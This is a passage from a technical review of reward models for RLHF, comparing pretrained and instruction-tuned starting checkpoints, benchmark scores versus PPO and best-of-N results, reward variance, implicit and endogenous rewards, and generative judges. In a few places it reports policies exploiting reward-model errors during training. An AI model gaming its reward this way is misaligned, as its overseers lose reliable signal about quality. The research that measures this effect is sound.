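No 2026 study appears to repeat the comparison between pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints. The reward model ablations in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) address other choices, including model size, reasoning models and starting from WorldPM. RewardBench scores rose with size for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, but all of them were Qwen2.5 Instruct models.

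Malik and colleagues report that a reward model from Tülu 3 8B SFT, trained on the combined data, scored 85.9 on the original RewardBench. The one in the smaller study scored 84.2, so 50 times as much preference data barely changed the result for this checkpoint. The RewardBench score for the pretrained checkpoint after training on the combined data is missing, but the institute has released those reward models, so anyone could measure it without new training. A score near 75 would mean that the large gap persists on the original RewardBench and that the choice of benchmark explains most of the disagreement. A score near 83 would mean that the pretrained checkpoint had caught up through preference training.

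Finding out why it caught up would require training new models. Researchers could train Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B SFT on random samples of 7,000, 50,000 and 350,000 pairs, with an equal search over learning rates and several random seeds for each combination. Training on the small samples should continue until validation accuracy stops rising, because otherwise a shortage of data would look the same as a shortage of updates. To test the effect of the loss, they could repeat the runs with both the regression and Bradley–Terry losses on responses that have ratings and preferences. Removing Tülu's own responses would test the effect of familiarity.

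If the format hypothesis is right, the pretrained checkpoint should catch up in every domain at about the same sample size. If the skills hypothesis is right, removing the safety pairs from the largest sample should reopen the gap in Safety but leave the gap in Focus small.

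## Whether a higher-scoring reward model trains a better policy

In the larger controlled comparison, Tülu 3's instruction tuning raised a reward model's RewardBench 2 score by 3.3 points. That gain matters only if the reward model also selects better responses or trains a better policy, and Malik and colleagues tested both. They found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of best-of-N selection well but didn't predict the results of PPO among decent reward models. The three highest-scoring reward models trained some of the weakest policies.

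### Best-of-N selection

When 113 reward models chose among responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their choices over the seven evaluations. The Factuality domain best predicted the overall result, and the Math domain predicted results on mathematics and coding tasks especially well.

Focus and Ties were weaker predictors. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven evaluations directly tests the skills in these two domains. Focus and Ties accounted for more than half of the RewardBench 2 gain from instruction tuning for all three instruction-tuned models in the previous section's domain table. Instruction tuning may therefore improve best-of-N selection on the seven evaluations by less than the benchmark average suggests.

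### PPO with 17 reward models

For the PPO runs, the team started every policy from Tülu 3 8B SFT and took the prompts from the Tülu 3 8B preference mixture. It set $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, to 0.05. The team used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, which ruled out Qwen. It averaged each policy's scores on nine tasks and reported the best checkpoint from several training configurations.

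On these tasks, Tülu 3 8B SFT scores 54.1 before PPO, and Tülu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a reward model, scores 60.3. These are some of the results:

| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B (after RLVR) | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
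| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, three passes at a high learning rate | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, deliberately poor | Tülu | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, deliberately poor | Tülu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

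The reward model with the highest benchmark score (72.9) produced the third-worst of the 17 policies. The best policy, which scored 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

Across all 17 reward models, the published RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the results of the PPO-trained policies. Without the three deliberately poor models, the correlation is −0.72. Over the same 14 models, the correlation with best-of-N results is 0.66. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out reward models that are too poor for PPO, but not for ranking the rest.

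Nine of the reward models started from a Tülu checkpoint and were trained on the Tülu pairs, and some also used the Skywork pairs. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Two of these reward models had identical training settings, and their policies differed by 0.8 points, so most of the variation in policy scores within this group is probably noise.

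### Does the reward model need to share the policy's lineage?

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of downloading the finished model.

Some of the runs use the same data, learning rate and number of passes, and differ only in the reward model's starting checkpoint. In these runs, replacing Tülu 3 8B SFT with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered the policy's score by 3.5 points when the reward model was trained on the Tülu data and by about 5 points when it was trained on the combined data. Keeping the Tülu checkpoint but replacing the Tülu data with Skywork's lowered the score by 1.4 points.

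Both reward models were trained on the same pairs, so the policy's own responses in the Tülu data cannot fully explain the gap between the two checkpoints, though they could explain the smaller gap between the datasets. Skywork's pairs have different prompts, but their responses also come mostly from Llama models, so the experiment does not show whether the prompts or the responses caused the drop.

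"Lineage" here refers only to training after pretraining. Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so they share whatever they learned in pretraining. Meta's argument for Llama 2, that the reward model should have the same knowledge as the chat model, would therefore not predict a large difference between them. Reward models that started from the final Tülu checkpoint, which descends from the policy, produced policies about as good as those produced by reward models that started from the SFT checkpoint.

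The more serious limitation is that the team trained only one policy. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might be poor at training any policy, for reasons unrelated to lineage. If lineage is the cause, the ranking should reverse when the policy is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Nobody has reported that experiment.

Other results suggest that this is not a general rule. Liu and colleagues used two Skywork reward models, both built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to train their own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. This is almost the same pairing as in the poor PPO runs, yet the newer reward model improved the policy considerably, while the older one made it worse. Since both reward models started from the same model, the difference probably came from their preference data. Dou and colleagues' POLAR models, which descend from InternLM, also improved a Llama policy.

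In best-of-N sampling from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the Llama reward model with the highest benchmark score selected better responses than the best-performing Tülu reward model did (56.4 against 53.8). It was therefore better at ranking the policy's responses before PPO began. The problem during PPO was either that its scores were inaccurate for the new kinds of response that the policy learned to write, or that it ranked responses well but gave them scores that were hard to learn from.

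### How low reward variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse the second possibility. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The researchers measure these distances by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses that a given policy writes to a prompt:

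$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance is low when the responses the policy is likely to write all get similar scores. If the reward model gives widely different scores to responses the policy hardly ever writes, that adds almost nothing to the variance.

A simplified policy shows why this matters. Suppose that the policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each complete response $y$, and that a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Leaving out the penalty, the gradient of the expected score is

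$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y')\big] = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The gradient is small if the response scores close to the average, and also if the policy rarely writes it. When every response meets one of these conditions, the objective is nearly flat and training barely moves the policy.

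Take a prompt with three possible responses and two reward models:

| Response | True quality | Probability | Score from model A | Score from model B | Gradient with A | Gradient with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.0 | +0.005 | +0.144 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.0 | +0.002 | −0.112 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.2 | −0.006 | −0.032 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Model B wrongly puts the bad response above the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%. But the reward variance is only 0.0002 with A, compared with 0.14 with B. After one gradient step of size 1, the average true quality rises from 0.400 to 0.402 with A and to 0.420 with the less accurate B, a gain about twelve times as large.

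The penalty makes the problem worse. With $\beta = 0.05$, which both teams used, the best possible trade-off between score and penalty gives an average quality of about 0.52 with model A and almost 1.0 with model B. Longer training would not close that gap.

Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would help in this example because it has only one prompt and exact gradients. In practice, a reward model may separate responses well on some prompts and poorly on others, and a single multiplier enlarges the score gaps on both. Training also estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, so a larger multiplier amplifies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change their results in preliminary experiments.

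Their main theorem covers language models that write one token at a time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average is over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, other things being equal. The proof has to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly, which it does by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score, but it does not guarantee that high variance makes training fast.

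*ReDit* (2025) applies these results by adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports faster training. It describes training time as inversely proportional to the variance, which overstates the cube-root relationship. Noise unrelated to the response's quality does not change the expected gradient in ordinary policy gradient training, so the speed-up is not direct evidence for the theorem.

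A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can train it arbitrarily slowly while an almost completely inaccurate one trains it quickly. Another shows that the better of two reward models can differ between two groups of policies, even if all the policies start at the same quality. The proofs use the simplified policy and exact gradients, and they show that such cases exist but don't establish how common they are.

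Unlike PPO, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This helps explain why an accuracy benchmark predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### Experiments on reward variance

To measure these effects, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They instruction-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and trained five reward models from the same checkpoint. For each reward model, they used pairs of the policy's own responses for a different share of the prompts in the preference data and kept the UltraFeedback responses for the rest.

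The researchers also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
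| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. High variance makes a policy learn faster, including from the reward model's errors. Early in training, one of the five trained reward models even worked better than ArmoRM, which supplied the true reward. But with longer training, gains from the trained reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

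After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. In four variations of the experiment with a smaller policy, the correlation for variance alone was between 0.26 and 0.41. Combining variance with accuracy raised it to at least 0.73 in three variations and gave 0.29 in the fourth.

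All five trained reward models started from the same checkpoint as the policy, yet their variance differed by a factor of two, so a shared checkpoint is not enough to ensure high variance. In one variation, the researchers instruction-tuned the policy on UltraFeedback responses so that its responses resembled those in the preference data. The reward model that had seen no responses from the policy then had almost the same variance (0.746) as the one trained only on such responses (0.755). Using preference data that resemble the policy's responses may matter as much as starting from the same checkpoint.

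In a second experiment, the researchers used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that raised the true reward most varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score (65.4), and the rewards it assigned had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised those rewards the most, but its errors kept the policies from reaching the best true reward. The researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO and with larger policies (about 3 billion parameters). The "true reward" was still another reward model's score, so these results do not show which policy people would prefer.

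This experiment supports the idea that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy, which is part of the lineage hypothesis. It does not show that the best reward model for a policy is one from the same lineage. Malik and colleagues cite the work on variance but do not report the variance of their own reward models under Tülu 3 8B SFT. The reward during PPO would also help identify the cause. If it hardly rose, that would suggest low variance, while a rise without improvement on the nine tasks would suggest that the policy had exploited errors in the reward model.

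### Later evidence

No 2026 paper appears to repeat the PPO comparison with a second policy, but several confirm that benchmark accuracy can mislead. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with policy improvement. Accuracy on the prompts used in policy training predicted improvement much better, which supports Malik and colleagues' advice about matching prompts.

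*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that write out a judgment instead of using a reward head. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had similar benchmark accuracy, but a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the policy, so this is the result the lineage hypothesis would predict, although the two judges also differ in size and training. Low reward variance cannot explain the collapse, because the reward rose steadily in both runs.

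The length of training can also change which reward model looks better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy trained with a fine-tuned judge reached a rating of 803 from a separate evaluator, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the original judge had a rating of 542. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint, so their results would not show such a decline.

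The study closest in design is *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025). Its researchers also trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, from varied starting checkpoints, but used GRPO and multilingual prompts. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on the researchers' own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. A benchmark close to the intended task can evidently predict policy quality even when lineages vary, which partly counts against the lineage hypothesis. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for its test of individual preferences, covering best-of-N and PPO. In both cases, the benchmark's own developers produced the evidence.

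*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. The reward remained well calibrated as the policy's answers changed, and the paper found no sign that the policy exploited it. But the policy improved less than the better reward would suggest, because many groups of answers gave it almost no usable signal. Only a minority of updates benefited from the reward's better ranking, much as the theory of reward variance would predict.

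### Choosing a starting checkpoint for best-of-N or PPO

For best-of-N, these results support choosing the reward model that judges the task most accurately, regardless of which model it was trained from. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the best starting checkpoint even though a Tülu model generated the responses.

For PPO, the policy's own SFT checkpoint is the safer starting point for the reward model because it worked well with this policy. Its benchmark advantage over the pretrained checkpoint seems too small to matter, since the reward model from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, well inside the range where all nine matched reward models trained about equally good policies. Malik and colleagues did not run PPO with that reward model, so whether instruction tuning the starting checkpoint improves the final policy remains unknown.

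Before starting a PPO run, developers can sample several responses to each training prompt from their policy and score them with each candidate reward model. The spread of the scores, after adjusting for scale, gives the reward variance. Labeling some of these responses for quality lets developers measure each reward model's accuracy on that policy's responses. Both figures depend on the policy, so developers need to measure them again if they change the policy.

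## Scoring responses without a preference-trained reward head

Instruction tuning teaches a model to write good responses, and a model that can write them may also be able to recognize them. If so, part of a reward model's accuracy is present before preference training. To study how much, researchers have scored responses without a preference-trained reward head, using the model's probabilities, simple classifiers trained on its hidden states, or judgements written by the model.

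### The implicit reward

A score based on probabilities follows from the objective that RLHF maximizes. For one prompt $x$, that objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a policy that reweights the starting policy by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

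Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

The equation for the score also works in reverse. Given any policy, it yields the score for which that policy would be optimal. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a preference pair and cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains is the implicit reward:

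$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward head's output. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −35 and lowers the rejected one's from −42 to −45. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% probability of the recorded choice.

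Before preference training, the policy and the reference are the same instruction-tuned model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. If the reference is the original pretrained model instead, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities ranks responses, and researchers use such log-ratios to compare model families.

### Reading a reward from a model's logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) remove the reference model. They argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward model, whose output they call the endogenous reward.

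The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. One version finds a Q-function, which gives the total future reward from taking an action and then acting well. For language, the action is the next token. The method chooses the Q-function whose softmax gives the expert's tokens the highest probability. Language model training fits the logits, the numbers that the output layer assigns to the vocabulary before the softmax, in the same way, so the logits $f$ are also the Q-function that this method would choose.

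To get from a Q-function to a reward, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the position that the token leads to. With $s_h$ for the text before token $a_h$ and $\alpha$ for a temperature, this gives

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{f(s,a)/\alpha}$$

$$\hat r(s_h, a_h) = f(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

In the sum over a complete response, every value except the first cancels, so the total is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$. Since $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the endogenous reward ranks two responses to the same prompt by how likely the model was to write them.

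Scores of this kind did no better than chance when Stiennon and colleagues used them on summaries from policies trained with human feedback.

### What the proofs assume

The argument assumes an expert whose text is close to optimal for the true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this assumption explicitly. The experts in pretraining are the writers of ordinary web pages, so the recovered reward favours typical text, whereas the experts in instruction tuning are the writers of the example responses, who were at least trying to answer well. The theory is therefore a reason to expect an instruction-tuned model to score responses better, but Li and colleagues did not compare the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of one model.

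Their first theorem bounds the error in predicted preferences. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context, and a response has $H$ tokens, the predicted preference probability is wrong by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 300 tokens, the bound is $150\,\varepsilon$. Since an error in a probability cannot exceed 1, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.007, and no real language model is likely to come that close on every token.

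The second theorem shows that a policy trained on the endogenous reward falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to $H\varepsilon$, compared with $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model. Both are upper bounds, so the smaller bound does not prove that the trained policy is better. Maximizing the endogenous reward concentrates the policy on the responses to which the original model already assigned the highest probability. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, the optimum would be the original model, and training would change nothing.

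*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof that logits are a Q-function and bases its reward on that result. The proof does not identify a unique Q-function, because adding the same constant to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the rewards for individual tokens.

### Benchmark results for the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on RM-Bench. They compared it with asking the same model whether a response was good and using the probability of a "yes", and with Skywork's reward model from 2024:

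| Part of RM-Bench | Endogenous reward | Probability of "yes" | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| Math | 56.7 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| Code | 53.2 | 36.8 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 86.4 | 95.7 |
| Easy cases | 86.9 | 70.7 | 89.0 |
| Hard cases | 49.4 | 57.8 | 46.6 |
| **Average** | **70.2** | **64.6** | **70.1** |

The method needs no further training, yet it matches a reward model trained on about 82,000 pairs, which is a notable result. But the starting model had already been trained beyond instruction tuning, so its probabilities may reflect earlier training on preferences. The Skywork model is also an old baseline, since one of its successors scored 96.0 on RM-Bench.

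The endogenous reward's lead over the "yes" method comes from chat, code and the easy cases. In the hard cases, where the wrong response is more polished, it scored no better than guessing, as expected of a score that favours likely text. Asking the model directly scored 8 points higher on those cases.

The benchmark score also differs from the quantity in the proofs because the team gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, the weight fell by 7% per token until it reached 0.03, so the first 49 tokens of a 300-token response carried about 65% of the total weight. With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel, and the score depends on the arbitrary constants in the logits. The team used different weights for its other experiments.

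In the reinforcement learning experiment, the reward came from a frozen copy of the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues call their experiments initial and report no comparison run with a meaningless reward. That comparison matters because in Fan and colleagues' experiment, a random, untrained reward head raised a Llama policy's accuracy on MATH by 13 points.

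The most direct sign that instruction tuning helps comes from a test with preferences from four fields, including business and entertainment. The team described each field's preferences in a system prompt, so the method works only if the model can follow instructions. For every field, the matching prompt gave the highest accuracy. In entertainment, for example, accuracy was 72.1% with the matching prompt and at most 52.6% with the others.

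### The same model with and without a reward head

Earlier work had found that implicit rewards usually rank new responses less accurately than reward heads do. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both from the same checkpoint, with the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss, and compared the results (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*).

One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model might have to learn to write correct responses as well as recognize them, since raising a correct response's score means raising its probability. Razin and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. To separate correct responses from incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of the correct ones need not rise by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 7, so a one-in-a-trillion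 chance of generating a correct response need not rise above about seven in a trillion.

They confirmed this with the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is much easier to check than to solve. The implicit reward identified valid routes in 99.3% of new test pairs, and a reward head did so in 98.0%. The model used to compute the implicit reward wrote no valid routes itself.

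The team's explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens in a response. Suppose a model with frozen hidden states is trained on one-word answers, with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected. The implicit reward can change only through the output layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. Training raises the logit for "yes" and lowers the one for "no", but doesn't change the rows for "sure" and "never". The implicit reward therefore cannot learn to distinguish between these two new answers, however long training lasts. A reward head scores the hidden state after the complete answer, so if the hidden states for "yes" and "sure" are similar, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

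Words that fit in the same place compete for probability, so making one expression of agreement more likely can make another less likely. Longer responses can make this problem worse.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and marked the agreeing ones as chosen. Both kinds of reward model learned these perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the reward heads were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

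The team also compared pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints in this experiment, which is rare. They calculated the direction in the hidden states that best separated the original chosen and rejected responses, then checked whether it also separated the paraphrases. It separated all of the paraphrases in instruction-tuned models and about 97% in pretrained ones. Pretraining therefore already supplies nearly everything a reward head needs for a distinction as simple as agreement.

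The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained all their weights. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test | Reward head (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
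| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The results of training on mathematics best fit the explanation that the implicit reward depends on exact tokens. After training on RewardMATH, a mathematics preference dataset, the implicit reward's accuracy fell to chance on similar problems from another source, while the reward head's accuracy did not fall. But after training on the general conversations in UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 10 points higher than the reward head on mathematics and code. Dependence on exact tokens does not explain that result, and the team does not identify its cause.

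Reward heads also separated responses more widely. After adjusting for scale, the average gap between two UltraFeedback responses was 1.01 with a reward head and 0.81 with an implicit reward. Wider gaps mean higher reward variance, which can speed up PPO.

### How much the hidden states already contain

If a reward head depends on the hidden states, the value of a starting checkpoint depends largely on how well its hidden states separate good responses from bad ones. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, measured this with probes. A probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model itself. Each probe learned from roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled responses to predict one quality, such as whether a response was harmful. The easy version of the test has two labels per quality:

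| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 |
| QRM-Llama-3.1-8B-v2 | 86.5 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 77.9 |
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 79.6 |

The second and third models are reward models from the same family. Their averages are only 2.7 and 4.4 points higher, so most of what the probes could detect was present before the final preference training. The averages are somewhat misleading, though, because five reward models scored exactly 90.9 on complexity, which suggests that their probes always predicted the more common label. The effect is clearer for harmlessness, where scores rose by 6 and 10 points.

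### Keeping the language-modelling head during preference training

Preference training can also damage useful hidden states, because the reward head starts with random weights. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the chosen response's hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,w$$

where $w$ is the head's weights. The first updates therefore push the hidden states of chosen responses along $w$, and those of rejected responses the opposite way, while $w$ is still an arbitrary direction. The network may bend features that it learned over trillions of tokens to suit a head that has learned almost nothing.

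*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) proposes keeping the original output layer, the language-modelling head, during preference training. This head and the reward head use the same hidden states, and a text-generation loss on the language-modelling head penalizes changes that would make the model worse at generating text. Askell and colleagues used a similar next-token loss in preference pretraining.

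Developers can keep the hidden states unchanged by freezing the network and training only the head. Razin and colleagues note that such reward models have performed competitively. However, the head cannot learn a distinction that the hidden states lack.

Later methods removed the randomly initialized reward head. *GRAM* trains a generative reward model on unlabeled data before training it on labeled preferences. *URPO* converts preference pairs, checkable problems and open-ended instructions into one text format and trains a single model to be both policy and judge. Both methods use the model's existing output layer to judge responses.

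### Models that write a judgement

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and outputs its judgement as text. The simplest kind answers "yes" or "no" to a question about the response, while others generate their reasoning first. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes one example, DeepSeek-GRM, which generates evaluation principles and critiques. Several sampled judgements from DeepSeek-GRM can also be combined by voting.

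These models need to be able to follow instructions before they are trained as judges. A judge has to read a prompt containing a question and two responses, apply the stated criteria and end with a verdict in a fixed format. Developers can then train it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can compare the verdict with the recorded preference. A pretrained model would often continue the text without giving a verdict in that format, so there would be nothing to reward.

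GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If a model gives a readable, correct verdict 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain none ($0.99^8$) and provide no useful signal. A reward head avoids this problem because it produces a score for any text from the first update.

### The supervised stage in RM-R1

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models and added a second supervised stage, called distillation, which fine-tuned them on about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the recorded preference and −1 otherwise.

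The prompt tells the judge to sort each question into chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria and applies them to both responses. For reasoning, it first solves the problem itself. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method on RewardBench with the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
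| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with criteria in the prompt | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with criteria and question types | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Distillation, which the paper calls indispensable, added only 0.6 points of the 5.6-point improvement on this benchmark. That gain is about the size of the standard error. Distillation restored the Chat score that reinforcement learning had lowered and slightly reduced the Reasoning score.

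The case for distillation is stronger on other evidence. In reinforcement learning runs with the 14-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply near the end without distillation and rose steadily with it. The 32-billion-parameter model's average over RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark, RMB, also favours written reasons:

| Training | Data | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on verdicts only | Distillation set | 76.6 |
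| Fine-tuning on written judgements | Distillation set | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts only | Full dataset | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then fine-tuning on verdicts only | Full dataset | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Full dataset | 81.2 |

Written judgements on the small set worked better on average than bare verdicts on the full one. The advantage came mainly from RMB, where written judgements led by 6.1 points, but they trailed by 1.9 points on RewardBench. This may partly explain why NVIDIA, which measured the effect on RewardBench, found no benefit from having its judge write out reasons.

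Chen and colleagues also started from reasoning models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. At 32 billion parameters, the judge built from DeepSeek's checkpoint scored 4.8 points higher than the one built from Qwen's Instruct checkpoint on RM-Bench, which rewards mathematical and coding skill, but 3.2 points lower on RMB. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 11.3 points lower on RMB. The checkpoints had very different supervised training, and their judges were stronger in different areas, as the skills hypothesis predicts.

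### The supervised stage in PersRM-R1

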